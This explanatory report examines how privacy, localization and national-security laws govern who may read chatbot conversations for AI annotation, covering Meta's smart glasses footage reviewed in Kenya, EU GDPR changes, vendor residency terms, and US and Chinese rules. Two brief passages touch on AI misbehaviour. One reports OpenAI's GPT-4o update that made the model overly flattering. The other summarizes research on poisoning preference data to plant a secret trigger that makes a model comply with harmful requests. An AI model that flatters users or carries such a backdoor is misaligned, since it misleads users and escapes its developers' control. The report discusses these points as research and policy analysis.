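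The GDPR has a few exceptions for specific situations, including one that allows a transfer if a person explicitly agrees to it after learning about the risks. The developer could ask the nurse for this consent, but ticking a box to "help improve our products" would be unlikely to meet that standard. Consent is even less useful if the data describes other people who haven't been asked, such as the nurse's patients.

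Anonymization avoids the problem, because the GDPR doesn't apply to data that can no longer identify anyone, but it lowers the quality of the feedback. If the developer deletes only the nurse's name, her colleagues could still recognize her from the mentions of her hospital and her depression. If it deletes those as well, the annotator sees a generic question about motivation and can't judge whether an answer would suit a depressed nurse. Replacing her name with a code generally doesn't exempt the data from the GDPR either, if the developer keeps the key. Discarding prompts that identify someone, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is simpler than rewriting them, but it may leave a model with less feedback on the personal questions where people's answers would differ most.

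### Meta's smart glasses as a test

The best-known test of these rules involved pictures rather than chats. The Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported in February 2026 that annotators at Sama in Nairobi were reviewing images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* gives the date as February 27. The annotators described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and sometimes seeing bank cards.

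The work was mostly image labeling, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, which summarizes the investigation. Annotators described and categorized the objects in a scene so that a model could learn to recognize them. They also reviewed transcripts to check whether the AI assistant had responded correctly, which is closer to human feedback. But the reports don't describe anyone choosing the better of two answers, so this wasn't preference data, and the case isn't evidence about whose values a chatbot learns. It is still relevant to the law because the transfer rules depend on what annotators can see, regardless of what they do with it.

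Some wearers probably did not know they were recording. The glasses take a picture when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, and according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors see intimate Meta AI visual queries from smart glasses*, the glasses can mistake ordinary speech for the command "Hey Meta". A feature called Live AI can also send video clips, but it was available only in the United States and Canada.

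This leaves some doubt about how much European material reached Nairobi. TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated* reports that the footage came from users worldwide. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, was more careful, telling the Swedish reporters that "if this happens in Europe", the processing lacks both transparency and a legal basis.

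If it did happen to Europeans, the test for a transfer seems easy to apply. Meta is subject to the GDPR when it serves them, Sama is a separate company, and its annotators viewed the data in Kenya. The EU and Kenya had been discussing an adequacy decision only since May 2024, so Meta would have needed contractual protections, as Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* notes. It may well have had them, but the public reports don't establish which safeguards covered the work at Sama or whether Meta had assessed Kenyan law.

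Meta replied that subcontractors review only the content that users choose to share, and it pointed to its filtering measures, according to *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026). But the people a wearer films haven't chosen to share anything, and a wearer who agrees to share pictures with Meta hasn't necessarily agreed to a transfer to Kenya. Former Meta employees confirmed to the Swedish reporters that software blurs faces automatically, but one said it sometimes fails, especially in difficult light. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that nobody anonymized the footage before review, which doesn't match the Swedish account. If identifiable faces sometimes get through, the material is still personal data, and Meta can't rely on anonymization to escape the transfer rules.

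#### What the authorities did

On March 4, 35 members of the European Parliament put the matter to the Commission in *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026). They asked what it would do, together with national authorities, to make Meta comply with the rules on consent and international transfers, and whether it would assess the privacy risks of its own plans to change the GDPR. Nine months later, no written answer seems to be public. Eunews quotes a Commission spokesperson on smart glasses, who replied in general terms that the GDPR applies whatever the technology and that data protection authorities are responsible for enforcing it.

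For Meta, that mainly means the Irish Data Protection Commission, which oversees the company's compliance with the GDPR. Figueiredo and Brandstätter reported on March 5 that the Irish and British regulators had both written to Meta for information. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the UK's own data protection law, called the claims "concerning". Little has emerged since. The ICO withheld its correspondence with Meta about the glasses when someone requested it, according to *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), a March 30 entry in its disclosure log. On December 4 the Irish regulator published a wider statement, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), about its recent contacts with several global technology companies over AI agents and model training.

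Kenya's regulator went further and opened a formal investigation. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, had asked it to find out within 90 days whether the people in the footage had consented, whether the companies had moved data across borders, and whether anyone had assessed the risks beforehand. According to Mwakilishi's *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta AI Glasses Over Privacy Concerns*, the regulator announced the investigation in a letter of March 31 and promised to publish its findings. It doesn't appear to have done so yet. Annotation can also fall under the law of the country where annotators work, and that law may protect people who have never been there.

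No regulator seems to have ruled on whether the work in Nairobi was lawful, and a Dutch court may rule on a related question first. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on November 26 to halt sales of the glasses and to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. She expects a ruling by December 24. A ban on training would stop annotators everywhere, including in Amsterdam, from labeling those recordings to train AI.

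#### What happened to the work

Meta ended the contract long before any of this could produce a ruling. On April 16, less than seven weeks after the Swedish report, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards but declined to specify which ones. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against annotators who had spoken to the press. The Next Web notes that Meta did not respond to the accusation.

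It isn't publicly known where the work went. Meta could have given it to another outsourcing firm, brought it in-house, or automated more of it. The Decoder reports that Meta already uses AI to suggest outlines of objects in images, which people and other AI systems then correct. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama will continue with data annotation and model evaluation.

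The timing suggests that Meta ended the contract because of publicity rather than enforcement of the transfer rules, although it may also have worried about enforcement. The case is therefore weak evidence that data protection law moves annotation work between countries. Even if Meta acted out of fear of the regulators, the public record doesn't show whether it moved the work to a country with an adequacy decision or to a firm whose staff were less likely to speak publicly.

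In the United States, a consumer class action filed in a California federal court in March accuses Meta of marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while contractors viewed the recordings. Hong (2026) reports in *'Feeding the beast'* that the plaintiffs amended the complaint on August 31 to include bystanders who never bought or wore the glasses. The plaintiffs now object that "persons overseas" inspect the recordings, but they mainly argue that Meta failed to tell people or ask for their consent. Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. If the plaintiffs win on their main argument, Meta might be able to comply by disclosing the practice more clearly, without moving any work out of Kenya.

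### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is considering whether to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of such data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets a company use the data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. AI companies often rely on this basis, but privacy groups dispute that they can, and one of them, noyb, has filed complaints in 11 countries about Meta's use of it.

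The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU technology law, would write this into the GDPR. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the proposed Article 88c would recognize legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI systems. The paper also describes an exception that would relax the ban on processing especially sensitive data, such as health information like the nurse's depression.

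The member states then changed their position at least once. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, they explicitly opposed the new article in a compromise text of April 15. By September the draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force than an article. Industry groups complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this didn't give businesses the certainty they needed, but welcomed that the draft kept an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI development incidentally.

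KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a report on a German AI news site, explains that on October 21 the member states agreed on a position that put legitimate interest back into an article. Companies relying on legitimate interest would not need consent to train on personal data. The Council's version is less protective than the Commission's in one respect. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI, but Soares reports that the Council replaced it with the GDPR's ordinary right to object, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. Sardeli argues that users would have to justify their objections while the companies continued training.

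The reported changes concern the legal basis for training, not the conditions for transfers. If they pass, a developer could use the nurse's chat with more confidence, but would still need standard clauses and an assessment, or some other ground, before an outsourcing firm in Nairobi could read it. The effect on annotators would probably be indirect. If developers train on more European chats, more annotation work will involve data that the transfer rules cover, and annotators in Europe or in countries with an adequacy decision might get a larger share of that work. Developers might equally turn to AI feedback, which lets them use the chats without showing them to a person.

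Another part of the package could affect annotators more directly. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* adds that the Council would let EDPB guidelines clarify when data counts as anonymous. If those guidelines treated chats as anonymous once software had removed the obvious identifiers, developers could send them to annotators anywhere, but a strict standard would change little.

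None of this is law yet. The part of the Omnibus that delays some deadlines in the EU's AI Act took effect in July, but the data part still needs the European Parliament's agreement. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the political camps there far apart in early October. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

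## Do localization laws and residency contracts reach human reviewers?

Localization laws and residency contracts mostly govern where data is stored. Few specify where a person must be to read it, so someone abroad can often view data that stays on a server in its home country. Business contracts also tend to forbid training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. This restriction probably affects whose conversations reach annotators more than any promise about location does.

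### What localization laws require

Russia's Law 242-FZ is the best-known law that requires a local first copy. The lower house of parliament passed it in July 2014 with a deadline two years away, and later legislation brought the deadline forward (Hunton, *Deadline for compliance with Russian localization law set for September 1, 2015*). Companies that collected Russians' personal data had to record, store and retrieve it using databases in Russia. They could then copy it to a foreign database (SEAMLESS Legal, *Toughening the requirement for localisation of personal data*, 2025). An annotator abroad could work from that copy if the company also met Russia's separate rules on transfers.

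On July 1, 2025, an amendment turned this duty into a prohibition. When a company collects Russians' data, recording or storing it "using databases situated outside the territory of Russia shall not be permitted", according to the translation in *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), by the advisory firm B1. The exceptions, such as those for court cases and journalism, wouldn't cover annotation. B1 was writing before the change took effect and had found no official interpretation, but it thought the new wording probably applied to contractors too, and doubted whether companies could still keep a second copy abroad. Denuo, a law firm, warned that using a Russian database only as a stop before sending the data abroad might become illegal.

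Neither version of the article mentions who may look at the data. If an annotator in Belgrade opened a chat on a Moscow server, the database would still be in Russia, so the wording doesn't obviously forbid this. That is only a reading of the text, and a regulator might object if the annotator's software kept a copy. The law matters little for the best-known American chatbots, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia.

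India's 2025 data protection rules let the government forbid "significant data fiduciaries" to send certain personal data abroad, on the advice of a committee it appoints, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. These are companies that the government designates because of the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle. The government can also attach conditions to other transfers, particularly if a foreign state might obtain the data.

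The cross-border provisions of India's data protection rules apply only from May 2027, according to Mondaq's *Operationalising India's data protection regime*. Until then, these rules don't stop an annotator in Manila from reading an Indian user's chat. After that, whether they do will depend on which data the government names and on what counts as a transfer, which the 2023 Act doesn't define. If the government named chatbot conversations and viewing them from abroad counted as a transfer, large developers would need annotators in India for Indian chats or would have to forgo human feedback on them.

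Indian law is much less strict about data coming into the country. The 2023 Act exempts Indian companies from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client, which benefits India's large outsourcing industry. An outsourcing firm in Hyderabad can therefore rank Americans' chats with few obligations under Indian privacy law.

Vietnam and Saudi Arabia also allow exports under conditions. A 2022 Vietnamese decree required domestic companies to store users' personal data in Vietnam but did not forbid copies elsewhere. Since January 2026, a newer law has generally required companies that send personal data abroad to file a risk assessment. Saudi Arabia's 2021 law would have prohibited most transfers, but the government replaced the prohibition with conditions before the law took effect in 2023. A foreign annotator may in principle view data from either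 country if the company meets the conditions.

New Brunswick's rule on health information covers access as well as storage, so it is stricter about human reviewers than any of these laws, though much narrower. Like the GDPR, these rules would not normally affect prompts that annotators invent.

### What a residency contract covers

Suppose the nurse in Lyon uses a chatbot at work under her hospital's contract with an AI company, and the hospital has asked for its data to stay in Europe. The company stores her question about her career and her depression, and a model computes an answer. Software may flag the question, and a safety reviewer might then read it to decide whether she broke the rules. An engineer might also see it while fixing a fault. A contract can cover any one of these activities without covering the others.

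#### Storage and computation

Storage is the easiest to arrange. OpenAI offers it in ten regions, including Europe, India and Japan, for its ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans (*Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*). Google keeps stored data in the location the customer chose (*Where your data lives and is processed*), but Anthropic offers only United States storage to customers who use its own platform (*Data residency*). A French hospital could get Claude with European storage through Amazon's or Google's cloud, both of which are listed under Europe in Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

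Fewer regions offer local computation. On its Enterprise and Edu plans, OpenAI can keep the model's calculations in Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates, but ordinary processors elsewhere may still do supporting work, such as extracting text from a PDF the nurse uploads. Anthropic lets its direct customers confine computation to the United States, but not to Europe. Both companies charge software developers who connect directly to their models 10% more for these regional guarantees on recent models.

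Under its EU Data Boundary, Microsoft commits to storing and processing European business customers' data within the region. But a setting called flex routing lets its Copilot assistant send prompts to the United States, Canada or Australia for processing when demand peaks. Microsoft turned this setting on by default for eligible European customers whose accounts were created after March 25, 2026. A customer's administrator can turn it off.

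#### Safety review by people

Microsoft also makes the most specific promise about human reviewers, in its terms for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. If software flags the nurse's question, an AI model normally reviews it first, and a person may read it if necessary. These human reviewers are Microsoft employees, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, they are located there. Taken literally, that rules out both a reviewer in Nairobi and an outsourcing firm in Paris.

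None of the other three companies seems to make an equivalent promise. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* warns business customers that safety review and product support may take place in any country where the company or its affiliates operate. Choosing where the model runs doesn't limit where that work happens.

Google can keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days in the region the customer selected, and authorized Google employees may assess them. A customer can't tell from the storage region alone where those employees work. Customers can ask Google to exempt them from this logging.

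OpenAI's terms depend heavily on the product. A company that buys ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organizations, can choose a region for its stored content. But OpenAI also sends a copy of every prompt and response to the United States for a limited time for abuse monitoring, according to its *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. A copy of the nurse's question would therefore go to the United States even if nothing about it looked suspicious.

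Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can choose a region outside the United States only if OpenAI approves them for special controls on abuse monitoring. Most of these controls keep prompts out of the ordinary monitoring logs, so a reviewer would usually have nothing to read. This protects the nurse better than a promise about the reviewer's location.

OpenAI makes exceptions. It retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them. It can also withdraw the usual protections from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk. Depending on the arrangement, people may then read content flagged by software. OpenAI doesn't specify which country they work in.

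It has become harder to use the most capable models without having data retained. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every platform that offers them. Its reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the conversations by default, only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and a log records every instance. These are fairly strong limits on who may read the data, but they don't restrict which country the reviewers are in.

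Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the system will arrive in phases from fall 2026, and some customers can use the models without retention until they move to it. The hospital could then keep the log in France, but the access terms would determine whether a reviewer abroad could still open a flagged conversation.

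#### Support and security staff

Even where safety reviewers are local, engineers elsewhere can sometimes see the data. Microsoft's staff, including contractors from other companies, may view data inside the EU boundary from outside it, usually to fix a problem that automated tools can't. Microsoft acknowledges in *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* that this counts as a transfer under European privacy law. The company grants access only for a particular task and prevents the engineer's computer from keeping a copy. Many services also let customers require their own approval for each request.

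Security teams have their own exception, because they work around the clock from several continents. They mostly use logs in which codes replace people's names, but in rare cases they may need customers' content.

The list of exceptions changes often, so the hospital would need to keep checking it. In January 2026 Microsoft added Anthropic's models to the transfers that its boundary permits. According to its notice on those models, they fall outside the boundary and Microsoft disables them by default for customers in the EU and the United Kingdom. But a separate setting covers Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft turns it on by default for European customers who joined after March 25, 2026. Two hospitals could therefore start with different protections depending on when they joined.

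Few of these reviewers are likely to supply human feedback. A safety reviewer's verdict might lead to a suspended account, but it affects a model's behavior only if the company trains on it. The residency terms are therefore weak evidence about where annotators work. A hospital could obtain every available location guarantee without moving any annotation jobs to Europe, because its conversations weren't going to annotators anyway.

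### Whose conversations are available for training

All four companies exclude business data from training by default. OpenAI's exclusion covers its business, education and healthcare plans as well as the API, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, though API customers can choose to share their data. Google needs cloud customers' permission or instruction to train on their data, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and Microsoft's Azure terms are similar. Anthropic's commercial terms have prohibited training on customers' content from paid services, but people who pay for a personal Claude subscription are consumers and come under different terms.

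Consumer accounts, by contrast, usually allow training by default. OpenAI has long trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic used to exclude most consumer conversations, but in August 2025 it began asking users to choose, with training switched on by default. Google has also used conversations with its consumer Gemini app by default, and has warned users that reviewers, including staff of outside companies, read some of them. The nurse has more control over who reads her question if she asks it at work than on her own phone.

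Some defaults also vary by region. In August 2024, Microsoft announced that it would train on consumer conversations with Copilot, but it excluded users in the European Economic Area for the time being. Meta began training on Europeans' conversations with its assistant in May 2025, later than elsewhere, and gave them a form for objecting. Either company may have revised its terms since.

Together, these defaults make the conversations available for training a non-random sample of the conversations people have. In a hypothetical example, residents of each of two countries hold a total of 1,000 conversations with the same chatbot. In the first country, 20% take place on business accounts and users have opted out of training for 10% of the rest, leaving 720 available. In the second, half are on business accounts and users have opted out for 40% of the rest, leaving 300. The first country supplies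 71% of the available data even though people in both countries use the chatbot equally.

User feedback may overrepresent Americans compared with Europeans, who have stronger rights to refuse. But American employers probably also buy more business accounts than employers in poorer countries, which removes many Americans' conversations from training. A student in Lagos with a free account might be more likely to contribute than a lawyer in Chicago whose firm has a contract. The first effect raises Americans' share of the feedback and the second lowers it, but without figures it isn't possible to tell which is larger.

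The selection also affects which kinds of conversations remain. Business accounts presumably contain more contracts, patient notes and company code, while personal accounts contain more homework and relationship advice. People who opt out may be unusually careful about privacy or discuss more sensitive things. Even within one country, the remaining conversations could misrepresent what people ask and which answers they like.

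Users can influence a model without an annotator being involved. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. This is fairly good evidence that users' reactions can noticeably change a model's behavior. OpenAI didn't break the ratings down by country, so we can't tell from this episode which countries' users had the most influence.

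Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the selection effect on training data. Anthropic has published estimates of Claude use by country, but they are based on consumer accounts, so they can't show how much of each country's use is lost when business accounts are excluded. They also don't show how many users in each country opted out of training. Measuring the effect would require comparing each country's share of all conversations with its share after both exclusions, then counting how many of the remaining conversations the developer used. The companies could probably calculate much of this from their own records.

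## How do the United States and China limit who may annotate?

Neither the United States nor China seems to have a general law on who may annotate AI training data. US law restricts which foreigners can see large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, whatever the purpose. China has a national standard on how companies should train and check annotators, and separate rules on sending personal data abroad. Most of the restrictions in both countries don't apply to annotators who write their own prompts.

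### The US rule on bulk personal data

The Department of Justice (2025) issued the main US rule, which took effect on April 8, 2025. It restricts access by six "countries of concern" to Americans' sensitive personal data. In July 2026, eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern*, a page of the online Code of Federal Regulations, still listed China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The department worries that these governments could use the data to blackmail officials, track soldiers or intimidate dissidents. The rule doesn't address how annotators in China might influence a model.

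The restrictions apply to deals with a "covered person", which can be a company or an individual. A foreign company is covered if it is organized or based in one of the six countries, or if covered owners hold at least half of it. A foreign individual is covered if they mainly live in one of those countries, or if they work for one of those governments or for a covered company. The Attorney General can also add people and companies by name.

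Under the US rules, residence and employer matter more than citizenship for most annotators. A Russian citizen who lives in Germany and works for a German firm isn't covered, but a Kenyan in Nairobi is covered if her employer has its headquarters in China. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio and an American citizen living in Shanghai both count as US persons, so neither is covered unless the Attorney General names them.

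The rule applies only above certain volumes, which the department counts over 12 months of dealings between the same two parties.

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genetic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data about the body, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
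| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Data still counts toward the threshold if it is encrypted or the names are removed. Some data connected with the government is covered at any size, such as a dataset that a seller advertises as information about soldiers.

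An American company may not sell data above these volumes to a covered person at all. Hiring a covered person whose work gives access to the data is a "restricted" transaction, which is legal if the company follows a set of security requirements. This applies to employment agreements and to vendor agreements, which include contracts with outsourcing firms and freelancers. (For genetic and other molecular data, hiring is prohibited too.)

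The rule treats hiring more mildly than data sales because of the presidential order behind it. The order told the Attorney General to identify types of deal for which security requirements would "adequately mitigate" the risk, according to the *Notice of Availability of Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that wrote those requirements. Hiring presumably qualified because an employer controls its own systems and can decide what each worker sees, whereas a buyer takes the data away.

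Businesses complained that the requirements were burdensome. CISA relaxed several details, such as how quickly companies must fix known software flaws, but refused to accept compliance with other cybersecurity rules as a substitute.

### Hiring annotators in China to review health conversations

Suppose an American company runs a health chatbot and hires an outsourcing firm in Chengdu to rank the chatbot's answers. The conversations come from 12,000 Americans, including a nurse in Ohio who, like the nurse in Lyon, mentions her hospital and her depression.

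The firm is a covered person because it is organized in China. The conversations are health data, which the rule defines broadly to include mental health, symptoms and exercise logs. The data covers more than 10,000 users and the contract is a vendor agreement, so this is a restricted transaction. Two orders covering 6,000 different users each, placed with the same firm in March and September, would also cross the 10,000-user threshold.

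The company must therefore follow CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025). These include two-step login, access logs kept for at least a year and an annual risk review. The full system controls apply to the servers that hold the conversations, but not to an annotator's laptop that only displays individual records.

The most important requirement for annotation is that the company "fully and effectively" prevent covered persons from seeing data that is identifiable, linkable to a person or unencrypted. As under European law, encryption does not help with annotation. The company must instead process the conversations until nobody could identify the users, even by combining the conversations with other data the firm is known to hold. It would have to remove the nurse's name and hospital, but might be able to keep the mention of her depression if nothing else pointed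 to her. For annotation, the "restricted" category therefore comes close to a ban on covered persons reading the original conversations.

If only 9,000 Americans had used the chatbot, the records would fall below the health threshold, and the firm could read their conversations unaltered without breaking this rule. If the records also contained users' precise locations, the threshold would fall to 1,000.

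Using freelancers might change the result, because the rule counts dealings between the same two parties and, read literally, seems to count each freelancer separately. A freelancer in Chengdu who read 40 users' conversations a day for 240 days would see 9,600 and stay below the limit, provided the platform showed her only her assigned tasks. But the rule also prohibits any deal meant to evade it, so a company that split up the work for this reason would still break the law.

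Subcontracting leaves a larger gap. If the American company hires a firm in Manila that isn't a covered person, the contract isn't restricted. If that firm gives the work to someone living in China without the American company's knowledge or direction, the deal remains lawful under one of the Department of Justice's examples. The company would violate the rule if it had set up the arrangement to evade it, or had hired a firm it should have known was a front staffed mainly by covered persons.

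Venezuela's place on the list could matter more to annotation platforms than China's, because many Venezuelans annotate for foreign clients, while Chinese annotators seem to work mainly for Chinese companies. Under this rule, an American platform can still send annotators in Venezuela invented prompts or ordinary conversations, but not bulk health conversations in their original form.

*DOJ's Data Security Program*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives July 8, 2025, as the start of full enforcement and warns of annual audits and severe civil and criminal penalties. Private plaintiffs have also begun to cite the rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that Google shares internet users' data with the Chinese shopping company Temu. The allegation is unproven, and the case isn't about annotation.

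### Government and military models

The bulk data rule exempts official US government business, including work by contractors and grant recipients. In one of the department's examples, a hospital uses a federal research grant to hire a covered laboratory and give it genetic data, which would otherwise be illegal. An annotation contract for a federal agency would presumably be exempt too, though the agency could set its own conditions.

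Older US laws already limit who can do military work. Under US export controls on weapons technology, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. Annotators of such data therefore generally have to be US citizens, permanent residents or refugees, unless the government grants a license. Classified material requires a security clearance, which is almost always limited to citizens. These rules depend on legal status, so a Chinese citizen on a work visa in Ohio could review bulk health conversations but not controlled missile data.

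In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as insider threats and corrupted training data. The act doesn't appear to set a nationality or residence test for annotators.

### Is foreign annotation a security risk?

Hovde (2025), writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the annotation industry deserves more attention. Her paper, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, is addressed to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. She argues that because annotation companies help design the data for each stage of training, they can often tell what a laboratory is building and which abilities it is trying to improve.

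She identifies three dangers. Foreign competitors could invest in American annotation companies and obtain valuable datasets or trade secrets. American developers could come to depend on annotation companies controlled by a rival country, and those companies might withhold data or deliberately corrupt it (data poisoning). Those companies might also dominate the world market, because each successful partnership brings in data that helps them win the next one.

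Her proposals mainly concern ownership. She wants foreign investors in American annotation companies to notify the government committee that reviews such investments, and she wants the bureau to keep companies controlled by rivals away from data for advanced models and critical infrastructure. She doesn't propose keeping foreigners out of annotation, and considers their participation healthy if the companies have more to gain from a good reputation than from serving a foreign government, and if the United States doesn't depend on them for critical data. She would also like American developers to remain bigger customers of Indian annotation companies than China is, so that the developers can press for better security.

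One objection is that American ownership doesn't keep a developer's secrets safe from its competitors. Hovde herself describes how some of Scale AI's customers looked for other suppliers after Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, because they were worried about a competitor in California. Another objection is that a narrower supply of annotators would leave gaps in American models' coverage of other regions, a drawback she acknowledges.

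Data poisoning is the danger most relevant to human feedback, but Hovde doesn't cite a case in which annotators did it. Experiments suggest they could. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr corrupted some of the comparisons in a preference dataset so that a secret word would make the trained model comply with harmful requests. They had to corrupt about 5% of the data for the effect to survive the whole training process. Their models were much smaller than today's, so the figure may not apply to current models.

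Still, two of the busiest annotators working together could have supplied 5% of Anthropic's early preference data, most of which came from the United States. Checking the busiest annotators' work seems to offer better protection than excluding foreign annotators, although a hostile government could probably recruit or pressure annotators more easily in its own country.

### China's standard for annotators

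China has written detailed rules for annotation itself. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), numbered GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies have no general legal duty to follow it. But binding rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to write clear annotation guidelines and train their annotators, and following the standard is probably a convenient way to show that they comply.

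The standard defines preference data as the scores or rankings that annotators give different answers to the same prompt, based on their preference. OpenAI's annotators did similar work for InstructGPT. But the standard's examples leave less room for personal taste. In one, a user asks for an introduction to Beijing before a trip. The good answer describes the city's history and sights at length, and the bad one advises the traveler to go to Nanjing instead. In another, a user asks how to download pirated software, and the good answer refuses and cites Chinese copyright law.

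Before they start, annotators must complete training and pass an examination on the relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, data security and recognizing unsafe content. They repeat both at regular intervals or when the rules change significantly, and those who fail lose their permission to work, at least temporarily.

The standard divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbiters and supervisors, and nobody should review their own work. If annotators disagree about an item, an arbiter makes and records the final decision. The arbiter can also discard the item or send it back. This produces consistent data, but it may remove real differences of opinion. OpenAI's annotators often disagreed, and an arbiter who settled every such case would have had a large influence on the result, whatever the annotators' backgrounds.

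The strictest checks concern safety. The standard recommends that at least 3% of the items in a dataset be safety items, which teach the model to respond acceptably to risky prompts. If more than 5% of the safety items fail their check, the company should throw out the batch. In a batch of 100,000 items with the minimum 3,000 safety items, that would take 151 failures. For ordinary items, the Standardization Administration of China calls for throwing out the batch if a sample contains any illegal content, while inaccurate items only have to be redone.

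A companion standard defines unsafe content, and its first category is content that violates "core socialist values". Annotators must apply that definition wherever they come from, so any differences in values between Chinese and American models could come from written rules as easily as from the annotators' nationality.

The standard does not restrict annotators by nationality or residence. It allows remote work if their devices and connections are secure, so someone in Nairobi could in principle qualify. In practice, an examination that includes Chinese law favors people who live in China and read Chinese.

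### What may leave China

China's limits on data exports are more likely to keep annotation inside the country, because letting someone abroad view data can count as exporting it. Under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, most companies need a government security assessment before they export sensitive personal data, such as health data, on 10,000 or more people in a calendar year. For fewer people, a company can use a standard contract or obtain a certification instead.

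The rules are looser for ordinary personal data. A company generally needs none of these procedures if the data covers fewer than 100,000 people, and it needs the full assessment only if the data covers a million or more. Data that the government classes as "important" always requires an assessment.

A Chinese company would need the Chinese government's approval to have annotators in Nairobi review health conversations from 12,000 Chinese users. The American company in the earlier example could hire the Chengdu firm without the US government's approval, but would have to disguise the users' identities. Chinese law would not be much of an obstacle to that contract, because the 2024 provisions exempt personal data that comes from abroad for processing in China and then leaves again, as long as nobody adds Chinese personal data to it.

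### Why Chinese annotation stays in China

Wu, Muldoon and Xia found in *Global data empires* that Chinese companies seldom send annotation abroad. Companies on the east coast, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, send it to poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Gansu, a practice the researchers call "inland-sourcing". They conducted 192 interviews between July 2019 and January 2024, most of them in connection with 11 sites where they also did fieldwork. More than half of the interviewees were annotators or their immediate supervisors.

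Some of this work goes to labeling bases, which typically have 50 to 100 annotators and serve a single technology company. One base in Guizhou is in a settlement for people the government relocated to reduce poverty. At the government's request, it gives priority to disadvantaged women. Larger sites of 500 to 1,000 people work for several companies at once. One relied entirely on interns from vocational schools. Another recruited people with good math grades for math tasks and preferred literature graduates for writing dialogue. Small intermediaries take orders and pass them on to cheaper towns.

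The annotators at these sites were mainly middle-aged women, people with disabilities and student interns. They may differ from young professionals in Beijing as much as Kenyan annotators differ from chatbot users in San Francisco.

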